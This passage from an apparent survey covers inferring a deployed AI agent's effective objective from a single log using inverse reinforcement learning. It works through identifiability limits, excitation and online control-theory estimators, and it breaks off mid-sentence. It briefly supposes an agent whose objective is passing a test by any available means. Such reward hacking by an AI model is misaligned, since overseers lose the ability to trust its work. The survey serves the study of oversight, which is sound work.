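# Learning an AI system's effective objective from one continuous deployed trajectory

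## Inferring an objective from behaviour: the problem and its terms

An overseer may have a complete, unbroken log of weeks of a deployed AI agent's work and still not know what the agent is pursuing. The log records, in order, which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, but not the objective that would explain those choices. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the part of machine learning that tries to recover an objective from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function, a numerical score for what an agent does, from observed, optimal behaviour. They had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill by example, and finding out what reward function a natural system optimises. The overseer's problem resembles the second, except that the system is artificial.

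The observed system is the agent under study, and the observer is the person or program that studies it. The system's trajectory is the sequence of states and actions it produces. The observer wants to find the system's effective objective, which is the reward function that best accounts for what the system does in use. This may differ from the reward function its developers trained it on, so the observer can't rely on the training code alone to identify it.

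### Rewards, policies and values

IRL models the system's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step from state s to state s′ by action a, though many papers leave out s′. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original value.

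A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the system picks an action in each state. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the value of a state under a policy is the return the system can expect from there. One more quantity does most of the work in IRL. The optimal action-value Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible ever after. It satisfies

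Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ].

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function R from behaviour, usually assuming the rest of the decision process is known, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses R to find a good policy.

That last assumption requires someone to decide what counts as a state and what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans, writing about learning from human behaviour, point out that video footage and history books do not come divided into states and actions, whereas a computer can store what was on the screen and every click that followed. An AI agent's log already has roughly this form, so their remark about people suggests that it is one of the easier cases in this respect. But an agent's knowledge is no easier to account for than a person's. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café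 that has already closed. An observer who assumes that the walker knew the opening hours will wrongly infer a liking for walks. The reader of an AI agent's log can make the same mistake when the agent lacks a fact that the reader has.

### Two models of how a reward produces behaviour

To infer a reward function from a trajectory, an observer must assume a rule for how a reward function produces behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) calls this rule the behavioural model and finds that most IRL algorithms assume either exact optimality or some form of noisy optimality.

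Exact optimality assumes that the system always takes an action with the highest Q\*. If the system took a in state s, then Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, a′) for every alternative a′. The observer keeps only the reward functions that satisfy these inequalities for every observed action, so a single suboptimal action permanently eliminates the true reward function.

The usual repair is the Boltzmann-rational model, which makes worse actions rarer without forbidding them. The likelihood of an observed action is

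P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The number β sets how sharply the system discriminates. Take two actions whose values differ by 1. With β = 1 the system picks the better one about 73% of the time, with β = 5 more than 99% of the time, and as β falls towards 0 it chooses at random.

The maximum-entropy model is closely related to the Boltzmann-rational model. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) developed a version of it for road navigation and driving, where the recorded behaviour is noisy and imperfect. In the later "causal" form, the system maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, weighted by 1/β. The likelihood formula stays the same, except that a "soft" action-value replaces Q\*. The equation for this soft value uses (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s′, a′))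 in place of the maximum in the equation for Q\*. A Boltzmann-rational system values each action as if all its later choices would be perfect, while a maximum-entropy system accounts for the randomness of those choices.

Either way, the observer can now score a candidate reward function against a whole trajectory by multiplying the likelihoods of its actions. For the Boltzmann model the logarithm of that product is

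Σₜ [ β Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) − log Σ exp(β Q\*(sₜ, a′)) ].

The probabilities of the environment's moves can be left out of the likelihood because they are the same for every candidate reward function. Steinhardt and Evans give the Bayesian form, in which the observer multiplies this likelihood by a prior probability for each reward function. Most of the computation goes into finding Q\*, because the observer must solve, or approximate, the forward problem of how best to act for every candidate.

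Both models assume that the agent is competent. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption "demonstration-by-expert" and treat the Boltzmann versions as variations on it. Trained systems can violate the assumption in ways that no value of β can correct for.

### Why behaviour never fixes a unique reward

Many reward functions fit the observed behaviour even when the behavioural model is exactly right and the data are unlimited. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch state that the reward function cannot be identified even from perfect information about optimal behaviour.

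The simplest case is a constant reward. If every step gives the same reward c, the return is c/(1 − γ) whatever the system does, so every policy is optimal and any record of behaviour is consistent with that reward. Ng and Russell treat this kind of degeneracy as a key issue, and suggest heuristics that select the reward function under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms other policies. These heuristics choose among reward functions that fit the behaviour, but they add no evidence about which one is correct. The Boltzmann model handles constant rewards better because it predicts that a system with a constant reward chooses uniformly at random, so a long run of lopsided choices counts against such a reward.

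The next ambiguity is positive scaling. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so an observer who assumes exact optimality cannot detect it. Under the Boltzmann model, an observer who knows β can infer the scale from how often the system errs. An observer who must also estimate β learns only the product of β and the reward, and so cannot distinguish a system that follows weak preferences consistently from one that follows strong preferences less consistently.

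Potential shaping is subtler. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and define a new reward function

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that this change never alters which policies are optimal. It also showed that any other change, apart from positive scaling, may alter them unless one assumes more about the environment.

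To illustrate the cancellation, suppose a system moves from A to B to C and then stays at C forever, with γ = 0.9. The step from B to C has a reward of 1, every other step has a reward of 0, and the potentials of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2.

| Step | R | R′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 1.8 |
| C to C, for ever | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 |

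Under R the return from A is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Under R′ the first two steps contribute 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.52, and the reward of −0.2 at every later step in C contributes −1.62 after discounting, so the total is again 0.9. The returns match because shaping always lowers the value of each state by its potential, and A has potential 0.

The probabilities of the system's choices are also the same under both reward functions. Suppose the system could also wait at B for one step, with no reward under R. Under R, leaving at once is worth 1 and waiting once is worth 0.9. Under R′, the same options are worth 0 and −0.1. The difference is 0.1 in both cases, and the Boltzmann formula depends only on such differences, so it gives identical probabilities. Yet the two reward functions would suggest different motives if read as descriptions of what the system wants. Under R, it cares only about the step from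 B to C. Under R′, it also gains from reaching B, and then finds C mildly unpleasant forever. No amount of behaviour observed in this environment could favour one description over the other.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterised this ambiguity exactly. A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy with known β determines the reward up to potential shaping and the redistribution of reward among an action's possible next states with the average held fixed. An optimal policy leaves more ambiguity, because it is compatible with every reward function that makes the same actions optimal. Noisy behaviour therefore carries more information about the reward than optimal behaviour, since the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses. This holds only if the noise follows the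 assumed formula.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the reward function. Skalse and colleagues show that it is harmless for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. But an overseer often wants to know what the system would do in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues show that where the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, for any choice of expected rewards, some reward function produces them and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, under the maximum-entropy model, an observer can reduce the ambiguity by observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, but one record from one deployment will not normally supply either.

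An effective objective is a class of reward functions that fit the observed behaviour equally well, and the class depends on the behavioural model the observer chose. Attributing an effective objective to a system summarises what the system does. The further claim that something inside the system represents one of these reward functions needs a different kind of evidence.

### One trajectory instead of many demonstrations

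Standard IRL data consist of demonstrations. An expert performs a task from start to finish, someone resets the scene, and the expert performs it again. Skalse and colleagues' theorems about trajectories assume the ideal limit of infinitely many runs, which reveal the policy in every state the system can reach from its starting states. An overseer with one continuous trajectory has a single start and no resets.

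In the example above, the system enters C after two steps and never leaves. A record of a million steps then holds one choice made at B and 999,998 entries about C, and a longer record would only add more entries about C. If a system can always get from any state to any other, a Boltzmann-rational policy will eventually return to every state, and one endless run is as informative as many short ones. Deployed agents often can't return to earlier states, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

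Even states within reach may go unvisited, and the better the observed system is at what it does, the less of the world its trajectory covers. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal system's behaviour leaves the reward almost unconstrained in places it never goes, except that those places must not have been worth a detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot that learns from a demonstration of navigation. The expert heads straight for the place of highest reward, so the robot learns where that place is and little else.

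Successive entries in a trajectory also resemble one another, because each state depends on the last. Skalse notes that the usual statistical assumption of independent draws from one distribution does not hold for state–action pairs. The likelihood formula is still correct as long as the policy stays fixed and the recorded state contains everything the policy responds to, so it fails if the system learns as it runs or keeps a memory outside the recorded state. Even when the formula holds, each entry adds less information, since ten thousand steps spent on one spreadsheet are mostly evidence about how the system handles spreadsheets. Control engineers call the variety that an estimator needs "excitation".

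The observer also cannot return the system to an earlier state to see whether it would make the same choice again. Take β = 10 in the example, so that the system leaves B at once with probability 0.73, whereas a constant reward function predicts 0.5. Seeing it leave once is weak evidence, favouring the true reward function over the constant one by odds of only about 1.5 to 1. If the observer could put the system back at B twenty times and it left at once in fifteen of them, the odds would be about 13 to 1. Without resets, the observer has to wait for similar situations to recur and assume that they are similar in the ways that matter.

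A trajectory also ends, usually at a point unrelated to the system's plans. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days in order to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the behaviour correctly 99% of the time. If the record ends on day 99, the model predicts all the recorded behaviour correctly. The same problem appears in the worked example, where the returns cut off after two steps are 0.9 under R and 2.52 under R′, although the two reward functions produce the same behaviour for ever.

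Steinhardt and Evans argue that long plans are easier to see in one long record of a single agent than in short snapshots of many agents. In a snapshot, two agents who act differently may have different goals or may be at different stages of the same plan. Coherent data on one agent over a long period let the observer watch a plan unfold. Steinhardt and Evans discuss human users of internet services, but their reasoning does not depend on that, and it should carry over to an AI agent whose policy stays fixed.

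### The AI system as the one observed

Research on AI alignment has mostly used IRL to infer what humans want. Steinhardt and Evans describe its role in AI safety as inferring human values so that machines can act on them. Skalse, in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, likewise presents it as a way to infer a person's preferences, and notes that some safety strategies depend on it. In the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human knows the reward function and a robot has to learn it. When a human oversees a deployed agent, the human, or a program working for them, has to infer the machine's objective from its behaviour.

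When the observed agent is an AI system instead of a human, theorems about Boltzmann-rational policies still apply, provided the system is Boltzmann-rational. Empirical results may not carry over, and a method that recovers drivers' preferences is only conjectured to work on a trained AI agent until somebody tests it there. An AI system may also give the observer less help. In the cooperative game, both players receive the human's reward, so the human has reason to teach, even if that means doing somewhat worse on the task itself. A deployed agent has no such reason unless its training happened to give it one.

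Whether the inferred reward must match the demonstrator's real intentions also depends on the purpose of the inference. Skalse observes that a match is unnecessary when IRL serves only to imitate behaviour, but crucial when the aim is to understand an agent's motives. Oversight has the second aim, so a method that merely reproduces the recorded actions is not enough.

An overseer can therefore compare methods by the data they need, what they assume about the observed system, and what they return. The data may come from one run or many, with or without resets, and methods differ in how much knowledge of the environment they require. A method may return one reward function, a probability distribution over reward functions, or only a policy that imitates the system's behaviour. Ng and Russell's three original algorithms are a useful baseline. Two need the system's entire policy, and the third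 needs a finite set of trajectories. All three assume that the system is optimal, and they use a heuristic to pick one reward function from the many that fit.

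## Estimating a control system's cost function while it runs

Since 2018, Rushikesh Kamalapurkar, Ryan Self and their colleagues at Oklahoma State University have tried to recover a machine's cost function from one trajectory while the machine is running. Kamalapurkar (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning in continuous time and space*, had in mind a fleet of unmanned aircraft in which people steer a few and the rest must infer a changing task by watching those few fly. Self, Harlan and Kamalapurkar (2018), in *Online inverse reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems*, hoped that such methods would also let machines detect subterfuge, which is close to what an overseer of AI wants. But these papers assume that the observed machine already has an optimal controller, and they test their methods on small simulated machines, not on trained AI systems.

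The setting differs slightly from a Markov decision process in that time is continuous, future costs are not discounted, and the controller minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. The state x is a list of numbers such as positions and velocities, and the action u is a list of numbers such as forces. The dynamics f(x, u) give x′, which here means the rate at which the state changes. The running cost is Q(x) + uᵀRu, where Q(x) penalises distance from a target and the matrix R penalises effort. At every moment the controller picks the u that minimises the total future cost.

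### From optimality to a regression

Let V(x) be the lowest total cost the machine can achieve from state x. Over a short moment the machine pays the running cost, and V changes because the state moves. If the action is optimal, the payment exactly equals the fall in V:

∇V(x) · f(x, u) + Q(x) + uᵀRu = 0.

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the equation for Q\*. A worse action would make the left side positive. Since the best action minimises the left side, the derivative with respect to u must be zero there, which gives a second equation:

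2Ru + Bᵀ∇V(x) = 0,

where B is the matrix through which the action enters the dynamics.

A controller designer knows Q and R and solves these equations for u, whereas the observer sees x and u and wants to find Q and R without knowing V. Kamalapurkar writes the unknown functions as weighted sums of known functions of the state and action, called features. Both equations are then linear in the unknown weights, even if the features are nonlinear. Substituting a guess at the weights into the left side of the first equation gives a number that Kamalapurkar calls the inverse Bellman error, which measures how badly the guess accounts for the behaviour at that moment.

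The smallest example has one state and one action. Let the dynamics be x′ = ax + bu, the running cost qx² + ru², and the value function V = sx². Each recorded moment then gives two equations,

2sx(ax + bu) + qx² + ru² = 0 and 2bsx + 2ru = 0.

Suppose the observer sees the feedback u = −kx. The second equation gives s = rk/b, and putting this into the first gives

q/r = k² − 2ak/b.

With a = b = 1 and k = 3, the ratio is 9 − 6 = 3. The observer can recover only the ratio, because multiplying the cost by a positive constant leaves the feedback unchanged. Kamalapurkar and later papers in the series fix the scale by treating one effort weight as known.

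The term 2ak/b matters because this machine drifts away from zero when left alone. The feedback that stops this drift with the least total control effort has k = 2, for which the formula gives q = 0. Only the part of the gain above 2 is evidence that the machine is penalised for its distance from zero. An observer who looked only at the size of k would overestimate how much the machine's cost depends on x.

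Larger machines have more unknown weights, so the observer needs many moments. It stores a selection of them in what the papers call a history stack, writes the two equations for each, and collects the coefficients in a matrix Σ. The terms containing the known effort weight go into a vector y. The estimate is then an ordinary least-squares solution,

Ŵ = −(ΣᵀΣ)⁻¹Σᵀy.

The unknown weights have a unique solution only if Σ has full rank, meaning the stored moments contain as many independent equations as there are weights. Moments that nearly duplicate stored ones add little information, so Kamalapurkar's algorithm replaces a stored moment with a new one only if the exchange lowers the condition number of ΣᵀΣ, which measures how strongly errors in the data can distort the solution.

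Self and colleagues applied the regression to a nonlinear system with two states. Its cost was x₂² + u², its optimal feedback was u = −3x₂, and the observer had to estimate three constants in the dynamics as well as the weights of the cost and value functions. The plotted errors converge, although the paper gives no final values. The value function is x₁²(π/2 + arctan 5x₁) + x₂², and the observer's features included x₁² arctan 5x₁, which would be hard to choose without already knowing the value function. When the features can only approximate the value function, the analysis bounds the remaining error in the weights by a multiple of the approximation error.

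### Learning the dynamics from the same record

The formula for q/r depends on a and b. An observer who does not know them has to estimate them from the same trajectory. The papers do this by integrating the dynamics over a short window, which avoids differentiating noisy measurements. In the scalar case, the change in x over the window equals a times the integral of x plus b times the integral of u. Each window gives one linear equation in a and b, and a second regression, running alongside the first, solves for them.

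In the scalar example, the record cannot determine a and b separately while the machine follows u = −3x. The integral of u is then always −3 times the integral of x, so the record determines only the combination a − 3b, which equals −2. The true pair a = 1, b = 1 satisfies this, but so does a = −0.5, b = 0.5, for which the formula gives q/r = 9 + 6 = 15 instead of 3. Both pairs predict the same trajectory, so observing the machine for longer would not distinguish them.

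The action has to vary for some reason other than the machine's own steady feedback. Both 2018 simulations used a prerecorded history stack to estimate the dynamics, but an overseer who has only one trajectory from an unfamiliar system has no prerecorded data to use.

The early estimates of the dynamics are also poor, which introduces errors into the equations for the cost. In the papers, the observer therefore purges the history stack once the estimates have improved, emptying it and refilling it with data from more recent moments.

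### When the machine settles

Purging creates its own difficulty because a good controller soon has little left to correct. In the scalar example, the controlled machine obeys x′ = −2x. If it starts at x = 1, after five seconds x is about 0.000045 and the action is about −0.000136. An error of 0.001 in the measured action, negligible at the start, is now about seven times the size of the action, so new measurements carry almost no information about the machine's cost function.

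The record now lacks excitation. The strict version, persistent excitation, requires every window of some fixed length to contain enough variation to determine all the weights. Self, Coleman and colleagues, in *Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this condition is hard to guarantee beforehand or monitor during a run. A weaker condition requires only that data from some finite set of times form a full-rank history stack. The observer can check this directly, and the stored data remain useful after the machine has settled.

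Kamalapurkar's 2018 simulation avoided the problem by letting the observer query the machine. The machine had four state variables and two actions, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 6 on the state variables and 20 and 10 on the actions. At each time step, the observer picked a random state and queried the machine for the action it would take there. A plot again shows the estimates approaching the true weights, but they used the query results as well as the trajectory, so the simulation does not show that one trajectory would have been enough.

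*Online inverse reinforcement learning with limited data* (Self, Mahmud and colleagues, 2020) proposes a remedy that the observer can apply without intervening in the machine's operation. While the trajectory is still informative, the observer fits a model of the controller. It then picks arbitrary states, computes what the fitted controller would do in each, and uses these artificial state-action pairs in the regression for the cost. Since the observer also has an estimate of the dynamics, it can evaluate the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation at states the machine never visited.

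In the test, a machine with two states followed an oscillating reference, with tracking errors e₁ and e₂. The cost was the sum of the two squared errors plus ten times the squared corrective action, and the optimal correction was −0.092e₁ − 0.230e₂. Self and colleagues first ran the regression on the recorded trajectory alone. The cost estimates hardly moved, because the tracking errors were already close to zero by the time the observer had learned the dynamics well enough to purge its early data. In a second run, the observer also queried its fitted controller at random states between −1 and 1, and the estimates converged to the true weights. The paper plots both results but does not state the final errors.

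The artificial data add no evidence about the machine. Everything the observer learns about the cost comes from the fitted controller and dynamics, just as the scalar observer needs only k, a and b. The method helps because a controller can be easier to learn than a cost. In this simulation the controller has two unknown numbers, whereas the cost and value functions together have five once the effort weight is fixed. The observer must still see enough variety to learn those two numbers, and must assume that the fitted rule holds in states where it has never seen the machine act.

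Self and colleagues prove that the errors in both the controller and the cost weights are uniformly ultimately bounded, provided the corresponding history stacks keep full rank. The argument for the cost weights follows a quantity E, a weighted square of the error, and shows that

dE/dt ≤ −C·E + D

for positive constants C and D. Whenever E is larger than D/C it must shrink, so the error ends up inside a ball of fixed size and stays there. D grows with the errors in the features and with the errors left in the estimated controller and dynamics. The theorem thus promises that the estimate will not wander off, but it does not promise that the estimate will be right. With poor features the ball could be wider than the weights themselves.

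### Noisy measurements and outside disturbances

Self and colleagues later recast the task as state estimation. They treat the unknown weights as extra state variables that never change, and continually correct their estimates of these weights. This lets them use a Kalman filter, the standard tool for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement.

Their simulation is the only one in this series with printed error values. The machine had two states, and the observer knew the dynamics but measured only one state. The table gives the sum of the relative errors in five weights, averaged over the last 30 seconds of 100-second runs, with fifty runs at each noise level.

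| Standard deviation of noise | Earlier regression method | History-stack observer | Kalman filter version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00007 | 0.00008 | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 5.52 | 1.47 | 1.41 |

A summed error of 1.41 over five weights is an average of 28% per weight, compared with 110% for the earlier method. These figures also depend on a known signal that the researchers added to the machine's control to keep the record informative. The signal combined four waves, the largest with an amplitude of 36. Someone observing a deployed system normally cannot add such a signal. Even with it, the estimates got noticeably worse under noise that was small compared with the signal.

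A disturbance causes a different problem because it pushes the machine itself. In the scalar example, suppose a gust adds 1 to x′ when x = 1. The controller still responds with u = −3, but the state now changes at a rate of −1 instead of −2. An observer who puts the measured rate into the first equation, with s = 3, gets −6 + q + 9 = 0, so q = −3, and would wrongly conclude that the machine gains from being away from its target.

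Self, Abudia and Kamalapurkar (2020), in *Online inverse reinforcement learning with unknown disturbances*, correct for gusts of wind by assuming that they hit the observer too. Two aircraft of similar size flying close together feel roughly the same wind. The observer knows its own dynamics, so it can estimate the wind from its own unexpected motion. It subtracts that estimate when it learns the other aircraft's dynamics, then uses the undisturbed model in the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. The method also requires the linear system that generates the disturbance to be known. With a suitable correction gain, the observer's estimate of the wind converges exponentially to the true value.

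The paper describes its trajectories as suboptimal, but only because a gust disturbs the path of a controller that would be optimal in calm air. If a trained system's policy is itself poor, estimating the wind would not address the problem.

### One controller, several costs

The earlier papers in the series fix one weight and assume that the data determine the rest. Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2022), in *Nonuniqueness and Convergence to Equivalent Solutions in Observer-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this assumption excludes many ordinary machines. It fails when a machine consists of parts that do not interact. In an aircraft, for example, the linearised equations for pitching are separate from those for rolling and turning.

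Suppose a system consists of two copies of the scalar machine, each with its own action and a gain of 3. The total costs 3x₁² + u₁² + 3x₂² + u₂² and 3x₁² + u₁² + 300x₂² + 100u₂² both explain its behaviour. Fixing the effort weight on u₁ determines the weights for the first copy but does not constrain those for the second. Improving one copy's performance never worsens the other's, so we cannot infer from the system's behaviour how it would trade one against the other. The same should hold for an AI agent that answers customers and maintains a database with no shared limit on time or computation: we could not tell from its log which job it would sacrifice for the other.

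For such a machine, the matrix ΣᵀΣ has no inverse, so the earlier estimators fail. Town and colleagues rewrite the update so that it needs no inverse. Their estimator looks for an equivalent solution, which is any cost function that satisfies the optimality equations and leads to the observed feedback matrix. Without noise and with enough excitation, it converges exactly to such a cost function, and it finds the true one, up to scale, if only one exists. The method assumes known dynamics, and it requires the stored states to span the state space and the products of their coordinates to span all symmetric matrices. Both spanning conditions can be monitored during a run, though Town and colleagues say it is unclear how restrictive the second is.

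*A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (2025) searches for the dynamics, the cost and the value function together, without a model supplied in advance. It proves that an optimal solution of its optimization problem reproduces the expert's feedback gain and trajectory exactly. Matching the gain and trajectory does not by itself determine the cost. In the scalar example, the false dynamics a = −0.5 and b = 0.5 with q/r = 15 also reproduce the gain of 3 and the entire path.

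*Inverse optimal output tracking for continuous-time linear systems* (Mo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes the feedback gain, the dynamics and the effort weight as given. Its method adjusts a candidate value function by gradient descent until the function implies the given gain, then calculates the state weights from the optimality equation. This is the step from k = 3 to q = 3, carried out for machines with many states that follow a reference. The method uses no trajectory, so an overseer would first have to obtain the gain another way, such as the controller fit of 2020.

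Two other papers aim for statistical consistency, meaning that the estimate approaches the truth as the data grow: *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) and *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026). Consistency helps an overseer with one deployment only if the estimate improves as a single run gets longer, rather than as more separate runs are added.

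### From a regulator to a neural policy

Nobody in this line of work observes a neural policy (one computed by a trained neural network), so applying its methods to AI oversight is an extrapolation. *On model-based online inverse reinforcement learning*, an Oklahoma State dissertation, includes an approach to modelling pilots among its applications, but flying an aircraft still involves physical dynamics and a few continuous controls.

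The assumption of known features is probably the hardest to carry over. A control engineer can reasonably guess that a cost depends on squared distance and squared effort. We have no comparable list of features for an agent that edits files and writes messages, and a regression can't give weight to an omitted feature. If the agent's effective objective includes passing a test by any available means, but the features describe only code quality and speed, the method will attribute the resulting behavior to code quality and speed.

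The next obstacle is the number of state variables. The simulated machines in these papers have two to four. A quadratic value function of n state variables has n(n + 1)/2 weights, which is 10 for four variables and 500,500 for a thousand. The second condition of Town and colleagues requires at least that many stored moments, all sufficiently different. Describing what a language-model agent has in front of it would take many more than a thousand numbers. The method also needs actions that vary smoothly, because its second equation comes from differentiating the cost with respect to u, which isn't possible when the action is a choice between two shell commands.

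Another assumption is that the controller is optimal. Every simulation with a reported result in this series used a controller computed from the cost that the observer was trying to recover, so the tests could not show what happens when this assumption fails. The formula for q/r gives no sign of such a failure, because it returns a ratio for any gain k, whether or not the machine is optimal for the cost its designers had in mind.

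Measuring excitation should carry over to AI systems, because it doesn't depend on linear dynamics. In any method that fits a reward by regression or likelihood, the observer can check which combinations of weights the record so far leaves undetermined, and report them with the estimate. The papers use a simple version of this check when they monitor the rank or condition number of the history stack. For a deployed agent, it could warn the overseer that another week of routine work had added almost no information about the agent's objective.

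Software may also be easier to query than aircraft. An overseer who holds a copy of the policy can run it on states they choose, as Kamalapurkar's observer did in 2018, instead of relying on a fitted imitation in states far from the data. The answers would come from the real policy, but the overseer would no longer be learning from one trajectory alone. The copy would also need the same memory and context as the deployed agent, or it might act differently in the same apparent state.

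## Updating a reward model after each observation

The regression methods for control systems need continuous actions and a list of cost features. Another family of online methods is based on the likelihood of the observed behaviour. The early methods in this family could handle a choice between a few discrete actions, and the most recent one replaces the feature list with a neural network.

### One gradient step per action

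Li and Burdick (2017), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, had in mind a robot that watches a person for a long time and keeps learning their preferences. Storing every observation and refitting the reward function to the whole record each time would soon become too expensive. Their observer instead keeps a current guess at the reward parameters θ. In each state it predicts how likely each action is under the Boltzmann model, sees which action the system takes, and shifts θ to make that action more likely:

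θ ← θ + αβ [ ∇Q\*(s, a) − Σ P(a′ | s) ∇Q\*(s, a′) ].

Here α is the step size and ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. The bracket compares how strongly θ affects the value of the chosen action with how strongly it affects, on average, the value of the actions the observer expected.

In the earlier example, a system at B can leave for C at once or wait one step. Here the observer doesn't know the reward θ for the step from B to C. Leaving is worth θ and waiting is worth 0.9θ. With β = 10 and a guess of θ = 0.5, the observer predicts that the system will leave with probability 0.62. If α = 0.1, seeing it leave raises the guess to 0.54, and seeing it wait lowers the guess to 0.44. The true reward is 1, which makes the system leave 73% of the time. If the system faced this choice repeatedly, the guess would therefore rise on average until it reached 1, where the expected change is zero. But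 the system makes this choice only once and every later gradient is zero, so the guess stays at 0.54 or 0.44.

∇Q\* is hard to compute because the maximum in the equation for Q\* has no derivative where two actions tie. Li and Burdick make the equation differentiable by replacing the maximum with a smooth function such as (1/k) log Σ exp(kQ), which approaches the maximum as k grows. The derivative of an action's value is then the derivative of its immediate reward plus γ times the expected derivative of the next state's value. The derivative of a state's value is a weighted average of the derivatives for the actions available there. Li and Burdick repeat this calculation until the derivatives converge, and call the method Bellman gradient iteration.

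The method works within one unfinished trajectory and stores only the latest observation and the parameters. It assumes that the observed system plans optimally and errs only through Boltzmann noise, with β set to 1 if the observer has no better information. The observer must also know the environment's transition probabilities and solve the planning problem again after each action. The convergence proof guarantees only a local optimum, so Li and Burdick run the method from many random starting guesses at once. Their proof covers a single state–action pair, and they state without further proof that it extends to the general case.

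Tests of the method used 150,000 simulated state–action pairs in each of two grid worlds. In one, cars in a parking area head for an exit whose position the observer must infer. The correlation between the learned and true rewards rose as observations accumulated. However, the simulation changed the state at random every three observations, so the data resemble 50,000 short runs more than one long run. Those random changes supplied variety that a deployed system's trajectory may lack.

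### Sessions and hidden states

*A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) describes a 2010 method by Jin and colleagues that revises the reward after every state–action pair. It predates Li and Burdick's method, although they knew of no earlier method of this kind. Arora and colleagues also define a general framework, incremental IRL, as a sequence of sessions. Each session revises the previous estimate using what the observer has seen since, which in Jin and colleagues' method is one state–action pair.

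Arora and colleagues' own method uses whole trajectories, and it is designed for an observer that cannot see everything. It summarises the record by the discounted total of each feature, averaged over trajectories. If n trajectories came before and the new session adds m, then

new average = (n × old average + m × session average) / (n + m).

The observer keeps n, the averages and the reward weights, and can discard the trajectories themselves. If part of a trajectory is hidden, the observer samples plausible ways to fill the gap under its current reward estimate, averages the features over these samples, refits the weights, and repeats until the weights converge. Once it discards a trajectory, it can't refill that trajectory's gaps, so the old average still includes samples drawn under earlier, poorer estimates.

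The paper proves that the likelihood of the demonstrations never falls from one session to the next, provided the data already seen greatly outnumber the new data. A second theorem covers the fully observed case. After n trajectories, the learned weights fall short of the true weights by at most ε in log-likelihood, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

δ = 2K exp( −nε²(1 − γ)² / 2K² )

and K is the number of features. With six features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the observer needs about 39,500 trajectories for 95% confidence. With one trajectory δ is about 12, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A further theorem allows for hidden states by adding the sampling error to both ε and δ. These bounds concern only how well the weights explain the behaviour, which a wrong reward function may do equally well.

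The experiment simulates a robot that watches two guards patrol a hallway and then tries to reach a goal cell unseen. Each guard can see three cells ahead, and the robot can see only part of the hallway. Over 100 trials per setting, the incremental method eventually learned about as accurately as the batch version, which refits everything, and was up to four times faster. When the guards were fully visible, the robot reached the goal undetected in about 65% of runs with the incremental method, while the batch version never exceeded 40%. Arora and colleagues attribute much of the difference to timeouts. The batch version ran out of time in more than half of runs when visibility was poor, but in only 10% when the guards were fully visible. Timeouts alone therefore can't explain the gap of 25 percentage points under full visibility, and they accept that other factors contributed.

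This method needs successive complete trajectories. An observer who sees one unbroken patrol could cut it into pieces, but bounds of this form normally require independent samples, and neighbouring pieces aren't independent. The method also assumes that each guard follows an optimal policy and that the observer knows the features and the guards' dynamics.

### Recursive Deep IRL

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for inferring an adversary's goals while the adversary is still acting, for uses such as cybersecurity and military planning. The method represents the cost function with a neural network, so nobody has to choose its features. Earlier methods with neural costs collect complete trajectories, simulate many alternatives, and then take repeated gradient steps over the whole batch.

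The batch is hard to avoid because of the maximum-entropy likelihood. To maximise it, an observer minimises

average cost of the observed behaviour + log Z,

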